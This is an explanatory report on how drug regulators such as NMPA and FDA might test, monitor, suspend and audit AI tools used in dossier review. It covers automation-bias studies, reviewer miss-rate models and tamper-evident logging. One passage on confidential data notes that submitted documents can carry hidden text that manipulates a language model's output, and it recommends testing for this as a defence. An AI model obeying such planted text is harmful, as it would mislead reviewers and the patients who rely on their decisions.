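Some tools make it very easy to switch language models. *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model* describes AskFDALabel, a tool for analysing drug labels that lets developers plug in different models. For testing purposes, each new combination is a new tool. Other changes matter too, including those to prompts, search settings and the software that reads PDFs. Ying and colleagues found that accuracy declined when they left full examples out of their prompts.

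A regulator may not know when a vendor has updated a commercial model. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes that some vendors change their models continuously without disclosing an exact version. It recommends keeping the inputs and outputs, or a fixed sample of them, so that researchers can still interpret a result after the model has changed. A regulator could rerun such a sample every week and investigate any sudden difference. It would be safer still for the regulator to require a fixed version in the contract or run the model on its own computers.

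After an update, testers should compare results on individual cases as well as the totals. The old and new versions may each miss 30 of 300 deficiencies but miss different ones, so reviewers who have learned where the old version fails would look in the wrong places. Testers should also withhold some test cases from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the tool until it does well on the test without improving on other cases.

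### Monitoring a tool and switching it off

The NMPA calls for regulators to monitor and respond to the risks of AI applications. It doesn't specify who may suspend a tool, or on what evidence. The full-life management mechanism it called for in October 2026 should also cover both points.

Reviewers can report the false flags and false statements they come across, but omissions are much harder to monitor. In the 1,000-section dossier, a random sample of 100 of the 933 unflagged sections has only about a 20% chance of containing at least one of the two missed deficiencies.

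Even large samples of unflagged sections give limited assurance. If 300 unflagged sections from similar dossiers all turn out to be sound, the upper bound on the share of unflagged sections with deficiencies is 1%. That still allows for about nine missed deficiencies per dossier when the tool finds 18, so the tool could be missing a third of all deficiencies. Running test applications with known deficiencies through the live system is more efficient, because each one directly tests whether the tool finds them.

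A regulator can use these test cases to write a rule for suspending the tool. For example, a tool admitted with a sensitivity of 90% should miss about 10 of every 100 known deficiencies. If the regulator runs 100 cases each quarter and suspends the tool after 17 or more misses, a tool whose sensitivity is still 90% has only about a 2% chance of suspension in any quarter. The rule should also name an official who can suspend the tool immediately after a single serious miss.

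The effects of faulty software remain after it is switched off, so the regulator has to find the applications on which staff used the faulty version and decide which to examine again. A wrong value that has already entered a shared data platform such as FDA's HALO will stay there after the tool is withdrawn. Staff also need to be able to do the work by other means for a few weeks, since a manager who can't meet deadlines without the tool will be reluctant to suspend it.

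### Confidential data and manipulated documents

A dossier may contain a company's manufacturing secrets and individual patients' medical data. NMPA wants to keep 涉密信息 and sensitive information out of 非涉密模型. The English version translates these terms as "confidential" information and "non-confidential models", but in Chinese official usage 涉密 usually refers to state secrets. A company's manufacturing process would more naturally count as sensitive information, which the Opinions don't define. Read literally, the passage would keep much of a dossier out of any model that the authorities have not cleared for state secrets. NMPA may intend something less strict, but developers need to know which reading applies before they choose where to run a tool. NMPA plans computing capacity for three separate environments: the internet, the government's external network and its internal network.

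FDA's rules on which AI models its staff may use have changed quickly. When the AskFDALabel researchers wrote their article, FDA did not allow staff to use externally hosted models such as ChatGPT or Gemini in regulatory research and review. The researchers used Llama 3.1, which an agency can run on its own computers. FDA now uses Gemini through a Google cloud service that, according to Athni, meets FedRAMP High, a demanding US government security standard. The standard covers data protection, so meeting it is not evidence that the model's answers are accurate.

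Testing can expose confidential data, because the most useful test cases are real dossiers. A regulator should therefore run the tests on its own secure systems and give the developer the scores and a description of the errors, but not the files. Submitted documents can contain text, sometimes hidden from human readers, that manipulates a language model's output. Testers should include such documents in the tests, and developers should limit what the tool can do in response to them.

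## What human checking catches and misses

A tool that has passed its tests still makes mistakes, and under NMPA's rule a person has to catch them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, makes this harder. A reviewer may accept an error, such as an incorrect product class, or overlook a problem because the tool didn't flag it.

Anchoring has a similar effect on drafts, because people who receive a first version tend to adjust it instead of starting afresh. Suppose a draft on a cancer drug opens with the two months of life that patients gained and mentions liver injuries near the end. The reviewer may correct the figures without asking whether the injuries should come first.

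Over months or years, people may also lose the skill to catch errors. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines this loss as a decline in existing abilities because automation leaves people with less independent practice.

### Radiologists who received wrong advice

The clearest experiments come from radiology, where researchers can show many readers the same images and know the right answers. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong.

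| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the drop is less certain because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so some of the wrong ratings might have occurred anyway. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies, that real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40 and that no patient's care depended on the answers in the study.

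A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham studied how people read mammograms when an AI tool misses a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the experiment, which appeared in July 2026. Ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool. On the cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently.

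False flags did not do the same damage. On cancer-free cases that the tool wrongly flagged, the readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. A reader can inspect a flagged spot and dismiss it, but has no prompt to look at a spot the tool missed. False flags may still mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in 7 of 30 when the tool had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

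A reviewer may trust a junior colleague's draft too much, just as they may trust a machine's. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally with either label. However, a colleague's mistakes do not spread as widely as a shared tool's.

These effects probably run in the same direction in dossier review, but their size may differ. Chen's readers typically spent about half a minute on a case, whereas a drug reviewer has weeks, can look up the source and can question the applicant. But a radiologist sees the whole image, while a reviewer with a 300-page trial report and a clean list of flags can leave most of the pages unread.

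### Better than a person alone, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

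On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The first comparison matters more to a regulator that must have people assess the drug. The second suggests that adding a person to a good tool may give worse results than using the tool alone.

How much people and AI gained from working together depended largely on which was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people reached only 55% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, an experienced toxicologist can gain from a mediocre tool, while a new reviewer checking a tool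 that is better at the task may accept its errors and reject some of its correct answers.

The results also depended on the type of task. People working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone when choosing from fixed options (*g* = −0.27), a task similar to deciding whether a document meets a requirement. They did better on average when producing open-ended content (*g* = 0.19), which is closer to drafting a report, but this gain could be due to chance. Most of the experiments predate today's language models, so the patterns are more useful than the exact figures.

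### Checking a language model's answers

Experiments with language models are closer to a reviewer's work, which is mostly reading text. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had access to it did not make full use of it.

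In another trial, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Researchers randomly assigned some of them to receive a language model's advice with serious errors planted in three of the six cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The course didn't prevent the errors from affecting their reasoning, and it's unclear whether it reduced the effect because the trial had no untrained group.

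AI helps people find tumours and polyps more than it helps them reach a diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this is because a reader can check a marked spot by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, according to Sánchez. In drug review, a reviewer can likewise check an extracted impurity value by looking at the source, but checking a benefit-risk summary takes much the same reasoning as writing one.

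These trials used short cases and tested physicians, not regulators' staff. FDA clinicians did score a search tool's answers for Proestel and colleagues, but scoring answers does not closely resemble daily review work. Someone asked to find errors in an answer will probably find more than someone trying to meet a review deadline.

A regulator could measure the tool's effect on its own staff by giving old dossiers to two groups of reviewers, one with the tool and one without. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, counted automation bias only when a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. The regulator could use the same rule for wrong statements, but not for omissions, where there is no wrong suggestion to match. For those, it would have to compare how many of the missing facts each group found.

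### Does skill fade?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for polyps in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI detection tool. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after, 1,443 in total. According to Sánchez, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the tool arrived and 22.4% after.

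The fall is large enough to worry about, but the study can't establish that the tool caused it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and doctors may have chosen to use AI on different kinds of patients from those they examined without it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the tool, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

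| Doctors | Before | With the tool | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the tool. After it was removed, they did no better than before, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, and they showed no sign of having lost skill or learned from the tool. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed, but they had gained nothing from the tool and so may not have come to depend on it. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

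The two studies do not settle the question even for colonoscopy, and they provide little evidence about drug reviewers. A doctor may look for polyps several times a day, whereas a reviewer learns over years, mostly by reading whole dossiers, where companies tend to put awkward results. New reviewers who only check summaries might never learn this, and a study that measures people before and after a tool arrives would not detect the problem.

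### How many problems the pair misses

A simple model helps to show which habits matter most. Let *t* be the share of deficiencies that the tool misses, *h* the share that a reviewer working without the tool misses, and *r* the share of unflagged material that the reviewer accepts without reading. The pair then misses

*t* × [*r* + (1 − *r*) × *h*]

A deficiency escapes if the tool misses it (the factor *t*) and the reviewer then either doesn't read the passage containing it (*r*) or reads the passage and misses it anyway ((1 − *r*) × *h*). The model rests on three assumptions: the missed deficiencies are spread evenly over the unflagged material, the tool and the reviewer err independently, and the reviewer follows up every flag.

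Suppose a reviewer alone misses 15% of deficiencies. The table gives the share that the reviewer and tool together miss, for a good tool and a weaker one.

| Unflagged material accepted unread (*r*) | Tool misses 10% | Tool misses 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 45% | 5.3% | 13.3% |
| 80% | 8.3% | 20.8% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 25.0% |

Of 1,000 deficiencies, a reviewer working alone misses 150. With the better tool, a reviewer who still reads everything misses 15, and one who skips 80% of the unflagged material misses 83. A good tool can therefore improve the review even when it makes people less thorough. With the weaker tool, a reviewer who skips the same share misses 208, which is more than a reviewer with no tool.

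The break-even point for *r* is *h*(1 − *t*) / [*t*(1 − *h*)]. For the weaker tool this is about 53%, so the pair does worse than the reviewer alone if the reviewer skips more than that share of the unflagged material. In this model, a tool that misses less than the reviewer cannot make the results worse. A regulator therefore needs to know its reviewers' miss rate as well as the tool's.

The 45% row comes from Chen's experiment, in which sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. If that fall had come entirely from readers ignoring part of the material, they would have ignored about 45% of it (1 − 39/71). This is a rough guide because it uses medians from ten readers, and because those readers did look at every image, but less carefully.

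The assumptions are somewhat generous. Reviewers and tools tend to miss the same difficult cases. If a reviewer misses half of the deficiencies that the better tool missed, instead of 15%, the pair's miss rate with full reading rises from 1.5% to 5%. Reviewers also dismiss some correct flags. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second readers missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings, and the AI had flagged the cancer in 13 of those. Dismissing 5% of the better tool's correct flags would add 4.5 percentage points to every figure in that tool's column.

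Reviewers' loss of skill is hard to notice while the tool is running. If a reviewer's own miss rate rises from 15% to 25%, the combined miss rate of the reviewer and the better tool, with 80% of checks skipped, rises only from 8.3% to 8.5%. The loss becomes visible if the regulator switches the tool off, because its reviewers then miss 25% of all deficiencies instead of 15%.

### Ways to organise the check

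Warning people about automation bias may not be enough, since trained physicians still followed wrong advice. Dratsch has suggested showing users how probable each output is, explaining how the system reasons, and making users feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published his study. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Accountability may help more, but reviewers who feel responsible still need time to read, and how much they read depends on how the regulator organises the check.

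In one arrangement, the reviewer reads the material and records any problems before seeing the software's output. Some breast-screening programmes have tested this. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it.

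Reading the source before seeing the AI's output removes most of the risk of automation bias, but it saves no reading time, and reviewers may anchor on their own first view. Goh and colleagues suggested such anchoring as one reason GPT-4 helped physicians so little, though they didn't test it. A regulator could reserve this method for the parts where an omission would do most harm, such as the tables of serious side effects.

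Checking cited pages takes minutes and works well against fabrications. Chase Feiger, whose company sells AI tools to drug makers, called human checks "very important in verifying citations" in an interview with Buntz (2025), in *Why FDA's Elsa AI tool was inevitable (and just the beginning)*. He added that people should also consider whether a reliable-looking source is itself biased. But the tool selects the pages, so a reviewer who opens only those accepts all the unflagged material unread, and the two together miss as much as the tool does alone. In the stability example, both links led to the right numbers, but neither led to the footnote about the drying sachet.

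**Random samples.** A reviewer who reads a random fifth of the unflagged material has an *r* of 80%, and the miss rate falls only from 10% to 8.3%. For a single dossier, that is a small gain for the work involved. Samples are more useful across thousands of cosmetics filings, where finding one miss may expose a fault that the regulator can then correct in all of them. They are also easy to budget for.

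**Planted errors.** A regulator can test whether reviewers are checking the material by planting known errors in it and counting how many they find. This gives more direct evidence than any log of opened pages could. Suppose the regulator plants 40 deficiencies in unflagged sections and reviewers find 10. If reviewers miss 15% of the deficiencies in what they read, they would have found about 34 by reading everything. Finding only 10 implies that they left about 70% of the material unread.

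Testing reviewers with planted errors requires someone to invent realistic ones, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. The worst outcome would be a planted error that stays in a real file and affects the decision. Using old dossiers avoids this, though reviewers may then guess that they are being tested.

A second reader helps much less than one might expect if both readers rely on the same tool output. If both read the same fifth of the unflagged material, the miss rate with the better tool falls only from 8.3% to 8.0%, because neither opens the rest. If they read different fifths, it falls to 6.6%. It falls to 1.2% if the second reader works without seeing the tool's output, which means reading everything.

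British breast screening already uses two readers, with a further decision when they disagree, but the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation in which replacing the second reader with Google's AI cut reading time by 32%.

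The table below compares the designs for a tool that misses 10% of deficiencies and reviewers who miss 15%.

| Design | Unflagged material that people read | Missed per 1,000 deficiencies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before seeing the output | All | 15 | Saves no reading time |
| Cited pages only | None | 100 | Cannot find omissions |
| Random sample of a fifth | 20% | 83 | Little protection for one dossier |
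| Planted errors | Depends on the check being tested | No direct effect | An error may remain in a real file |
| Two readers, same fifth | 20%, twice | 80 | Both skip the same material |
| One reads a fifth, the other everything without the output | 120% in total | 12 | Costs more than a full reading |

A regulator can also combine designs and assign more people to the riskier cases. Sweden's MASAI trial did this with 105,934 women. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader with AI. The riskiest went to two readers. According to Sánchez, the workload was 44% lower than with standard double reading, and detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI.

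MASAI is the best evidence that less human checking can be safe, but at least one person still read every image in the trial. The researchers could also count the cancers that surfaced later, while a regulator rarely gets such clear feedback. If a reviewer overlooks a weak stability study, nobody may ever connect a bad batch with that mistake.

### Approving 148,813 redactions

Figures from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), FDA's parent department, show how quickly an AI tool can produce more work than people can check. HHS is testing a system that proposes redactions, the parts of a document to black out before the government releases it under the Freedom of Information Act. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* reports that one run applied 148,813 redactions to 13,089 pages, about 11 per page, in 8 hours and 4 minutes. HHS says that human analysts review and approve all the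 system's suggestions.

At five seconds each, approving them would take about 207 hours, or 26 working days for one person. To keep pace with the software, HHS would need about 26 people working without a break. Five seconds is enough to recognise a home address but probably too little to judge whether a production figure is a trade secret. HHS does not report how many hours its analysts spent on this run.

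Reviewers could save time by approving repeated items together. If the same private telephone number appears on 400 pages, one decision may cover all of them. This works less well for names, because an official's name may be public in one document and need protection in another.

An analyst can carefully check every redaction and still miss a patient's name that the system left visible, because finding it requires reading the page. HHS says the system left no name, personal address or identifying number unredacted "in the pages manually reviewed". The wording suggests that analysts did not read every page, and HHS doesn't say how many they read. At two minutes a page, reading the whole run would take about 436 hours.

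The opposite error is blacking out too much. *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* (Dent, 2026) raises the concern that AI could lead agencies to withhold more information. A system that removed every doubtful phrase would pass a check for visible names, and hurried analysts might approve the unnecessary redactions. The person who requested the records could not see what had been removed.

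Analysts could instead spend the 207 hours looking for both missed names and unnecessary redactions. At two minutes a page, they could read about 6,200 pages, nearly half the run. They would leave the rest unchecked, which may be unacceptable for medical records but reasonable for routine correspondence.

### Whether people can keep checking

Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a person at every step is "untenable" after cuts to government staff and contracts, according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He would let AI agents work alone if they had minimal privileges, ran in a well-protected network and were continuously monitored.

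The FDA faces a similar shortage, with more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, 2026). Buntz reports that Makary, the agency's former commissioner, had claimed Elsa could cut certain document checks from two or three days to six minutes. If a person then spent two days confirming the result, almost all the time saved would be lost. Rojas is right that regulators cannot have both the full time saving and a full human check.

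His safeguards suit the IT systems he is responsible for better than they suit scientific review. Limited privileges can stop an agent from deleting files or sending data outside the agency, but not from writing a summary that leaves out three patients with liver injury, because that requires no special privileges. Network monitoring would miss the omission too, since it would record the agent's activity as normal.

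Other officials at the conference argued for keeping people involved. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said that whoever hands over a dangerous tool remains responsible for the consequences. Kevin Walsh, who leads an IT and cybersecurity team at the government's audit office, said agencies need the expertise to recognise when a tool is wrong. Maintaining that expertise costs money even when the tool works well, because staff have to keep doing some of the work themselves. Sánchez proposes regularly testing how well people perform without AI and recording how often they overrule it, though neither measure has yet been shown to be useful.

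For a cosmetics label, where mistakes are easier to correct, a regulator can reasonably rely on quick checks and samples. Cost is a much weaker reason to limit checking for the main trials of a new drug. Paying a few reviewers to read the safety tables for several more days is a small expense compared with the harm a missed danger could do to thousands of patients. NMPA has not defined the re-check, so the regulators who use the tools have to decide how much their staff will read in each case.

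## What a full record has to contain

The third part of the Chinese rule requires every step to leave a trace, however much of a dossier the reviewer reads. In the Opinions, NMPA also promises transparency requirements for algorithms, but it doesn't list what the record of a review must contain. One way to draw up that list is to imagine that an approved drug has harmed people and ask what investigators would need to know.

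### Questions after a drug does harm

Suppose the regulator approved the tablet in the stability example with a shelf life of 24 months, relying on the false sentence about the bottle. Two years later patients fall ill, and a laboratory finds too much of the impurity in tablets near the end of their shelf life. Investigators would ask:

- What did the tool receive: the company's page, or an extract without the footnote?
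- What did the tool return?
- What did the reviewer change?
- Who accepted the result, and which pages had that person opened?
- Would a later version of the tool have given a different answer?

The answers matter because the same false sentence can have several causes. If the software dropped the footnote, the regulator has to find every other application that the same version processed. If the software reported the sachet and the reviewer deleted the remark, those other applications may be fine, but the reviewer's other work needs to be checked. If the company never included the footnote, the investigators should question the company.

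Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a similar case, also invented. A hospital group uses a language model to draft doctors' notes, then discovers that patients with abnormal test results waited too long for follow-up. To find out whether the drafts contributed, the hospital needs to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it had, and how often doctors accepted its text almost unedited. In many organisations, these details are spread across the vendor's documents, configuration files and emails. The researchers propose putting them in a single chronological record. They add that such a record shows the order of events but not their cause, so investigators still have to interpret it.

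### The fields and the reasons for them

| Field | What to store | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|---|
| Dossier version | Submission number and exact files | The company may have replaced the page since |
| Model and version | Also the versions of the search software and PDF reader | The fault may lie in any of them |
| Settings | Degree of randomness, length limits, number of passages searched for | A tight limit can cut off a footnote |
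| Prompt | The full text, including instructions the developer added | A request for "changed values" leaves out changed notes |
| Passages retrieved | The exact text the model received, and any pages the software couldn't read | Separates a failed search from a wrong answer |
| Raw output | The whole answer before anyone edits it | A rerun may produce a different one |
| Page references | File, page and position for each statement | Lets a second person find the source quickly |
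| Reviewer's edits | Each change, with a short reason | Separates the reviewer's judgement from the tool's text |
| Time spent | How long each source page was open | Can rule out careful reading |
| Signature | The person, their role and the exact text they signed | Ties a named person to one version |
| Overrides | Flags dismissed and proposals rejected, with reasons | Exposes false flags and real problems dismissed by mistake |

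If several agents work in a chain, the record needs the input and output of each one. Otherwise the investigators would see the correct page at the start and the false sentence at the end, but not which agent left out the footnote.

The record should include the passages and the raw output, although they take up the most space and developers may be tempted to leave them out. The demonstration program by Ojewale and colleagues stores only a short code calculated from each request and answer, with an optional preview, and they recommend limiting sensitive text in logs. That is sensible for a bank's public chatbot, but a drug review needs the text itself. The code can confirm that a copy of an answer is genuine, but it can't restore an answer nobody kept. The regulator already holds the dossier in confidence, so keeping extracts on the same secure system adds little risk.

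Two draft technical standards on AI logging support the logging requirement in the EU AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, noted in June that neither was final. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its last draft, and the European one, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), had been out for comment since 28 May.

According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German association for electrical engineering, an earlier draft of the international standard calls for log entries during normal operation, when automated monitoring finds something, and when a person intervenes. The entries cover error codes and severity, any retries, the time, the component involved and, where privacy permits, the user. The draft doesn't prescribe a format, but an annex offers a sample structure.

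Much of that list concerns errors the software detects. The program that dropped the footnote detected none, so its error log for that day would be empty. The EU AI Act's minimum record for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, is closer to what a drug regulator needs. According to VDE, that record must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

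### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

A full record needs more than the prompt, because a language model often answers the same prompt differently. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Many tools then pick a token at random, weighted by those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always gets the same answer.

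In practice, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because computers round. BF16, a number format that many language models use, has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back down to 1.

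Such a difference matters when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same question, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size (the number of requests a computer processes together). Two were reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps. On a set of competition maths problems, the accuracy of one of these had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. The accuracy of a conventional model of similar size varied by less than 2 points. A more precise number format eliminated the variation on this test for both models. A reasoning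 model that drafts a benefit-risk summary also produces long text in which one early word can change what follows, although the task is very different from solving maths problems.

Reviewers cannot control the batch size. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, who argue that changing demand on the server is the main reason answers vary. When demand changes, the server groups requests into different batches, which can change the order in which it adds numbers. A reviewer's answer may depend on how many colleagues are using the tool at that moment. Developers can fix the seed, the number that starts the random draw, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this removes only the randomness of the draw, not the effect of the batch.

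*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that a model's answers vary less between runs when they are short, because fewer tokens could change, and when the model is nearly certain of each token. An extracted impurity value will usually be the same if the model is run twice, but a ten-page summary probably won't be.

Engineers can make the calculation independent of the batch, but it then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is a solvable engineering problem. It also describes a method whose overhead depends on how many requests need to be repeatable, so a regulator could limit the overhead to requests that feed into a signed assessment.

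Even then, repeating the run requires the same model and software, and the vendor may have withdrawn both by the time patients fall ill. The regulator therefore has to store the output itself. Ten pages of plain text take up about 30 kilobytes, far less than one scanned page.

Investigators still need reruns to find out whether a later tool would have done better. They should give the stored passages to the current version several times. If it mentions the sachet in seven runs out of ten, a reviewer who asked once would still have had a 30% chance of getting an answer that left it out. If the stored passages lack the footnote, the investigators have to start again from the company's original page.

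### Protecting the record from later changes

Version control software keeps every earlier state of a file, with the author and time of each change. It suits the reviewer's draft because it can show the tool's sentence next to the signed one. Ojewale and colleagues would also keep prompts and search settings under version control, because a small change to either can alter thousands of answers. Each log entry also needs a time stamp with the time zone, taken from a clock shared by all the systems. Otherwise a reviewer's approval might appear in the log before the output they approved.

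The software can link the entries with hashes to expose later tampering. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash. A simplified version uses two-digit codes. It starts with the code 13, and for each new entry it multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the last two digits.

| Entry | Calculation | Code |
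|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool reported 2 differences | 7 × 13 + 2 = 93 | 93 |
| 2. Reviewer opened 1 page | 7 × 93 + 1 = 652 | 52 |
| 3. Reviewer accepted 2 differences | 7 × 52 + 2 = 366 | 66 |

After patients fall ill, someone changes the second entry to "opened 4 pages". The calculation now gives 655, so the code should be 55, but the log has 52. If the person replaces that code as well, the third entry comes to 387 and should have the code 87, but the log has 66. To hide the change, they have to replace the code in every later entry too. Because these codes have only two digits, a different entry could have the same code by chance. The program by Ojewale and colleagues uses SHA-256, a standard method whose codes have 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. A checking function recalculates the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

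An administrator with full access could still rewrite the whole chain from the second entry onwards. The regulator can make this detectable by sending the latest code to an outside time-stamping service every night. If the service holds 66 and the log now ends in 87, someone has altered it. The outside copy also helps reveal deletions from the end of the log. Ojewale and colleagues present the recalculation as a test for missing entries too, but if someone deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain, and only a person who knows the last code from elsewhere would notice.

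None of this makes an entry true. If the software records the wrong page number, the chain will preserve the wrong page number.

The regulator also needs a log of who has viewed, searched or exported the record. Ojewale and colleagues make each export a new entry in the log. They also offer a way to link records without copying them, which provinces that share a tool could use. The province that tested the tool could publish a signed reference to its test report, with the version number and a hash, and the others could check that they run the same version.

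How long to keep the record depends partly on the law. According to VDE, the draft international standard doesn't require developers to keep every log indefinitely, only those needed for legal or regulatory purposes. A drug's harms may appear years after approval, so a regulator could reasonably keep the record for as long as the drug is on sale and for some years afterwards. It could delete technical details such as retries much sooner. But keeping only the entries that support sentences in the signed report would be a mistake, because an answer such as "no other differences found" may be the reason a reviewer stopped reading, even though the report doesn't mention it.

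If the software stores long texts separately and puts only their hashes in the log, the regulator can later delete a text without breaking the chain.

### One deficiency from source page to signed report

In this invented example, the developer has repaired the tool so that it reads footnotes and compares the tested bottle with the one proposed for sale. The record below covers the one deficiency the repaired tool flags.

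| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and time | No. 0417, 3 November 2026, 10:05:12, Beijing time |
| Dossier version | Submission 3, the company's answer to question 12 |
| Source pages | Stability data, page 14, footnote to the 24-month results; packaging description, page 6 |
| Tool | Stability checker 2.3, PDF reader 5.1, exact model version, link to the approval for this use |
| Settings | Temperature 0; up to five passages |
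| Prompt | "Compare the packaging of the tested samples with the packaging proposed for sale. List every difference and cite the page." |
| Passages retrieved | Page 14: "Stored in the bottle proposed for sale, with a drying sachet added." Page 6: "White plastic bottle with screw cap, containing 30 tablets." |
| Pages not read | None in these two documents |
| Raw output | "The tested bottle contained a drying sachet (page 14). The proposed bottle does not (page 6). Importance: minor. Suggested action: ask the company to correct the packaging description." |
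| Time spent | Page 14 open for 3 min 10 s, page 6 for 1 min 25 s, original stability table for 4 min 5 s |
| Override | Importance changed from minor to major. Reason: "The sachet may explain the fall in the impurity from 0.48% to 0.31%." |
| Edit | Suggested action replaced with: "Add the sachet to the pack on sale, or justify the shelf life with results obtained without it." Reason: "The pack on sale has to match the pack tested." |
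| Sentence in the signed report | "The 24-month impurity result of 0.31% comes from bottles with a drying sachet, which the company does not propose to sell, so it does not support the shelf life of the proposed pack." |
| Signature | L. Wang, quality reviewer, 10:31:40, for this exact text |
| Hashes | Previous entry 7c1e…, this entry 9b40… |

A person can trace the sentence in the report back to the footnote in a minute. If PDF reader 5.1 turns out to be faulty, they can also search for every record that lists that version. The record also shows what the tool and the reviewer each contributed. The tool found the mismatch but classified it as a paperwork error, and the reviewer recognised that it undermined the evidence.

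Ojewale and colleagues also want the log to include decisions about the tool itself, such as who approved it, for which tasks and with what exceptions. The software could block a new version from starting until someone has recorded an approval for it.

In the original example, before the repair, the same kind of record would have looked normal, with two changed values, two correct page references and an acceptance. The only sign of the fault would have been the footnote missing from the stored extract of page 14, and a reader would have had to compare the extract with the page to notice it. The record should therefore include the extracts, even though nobody will look at most of them.

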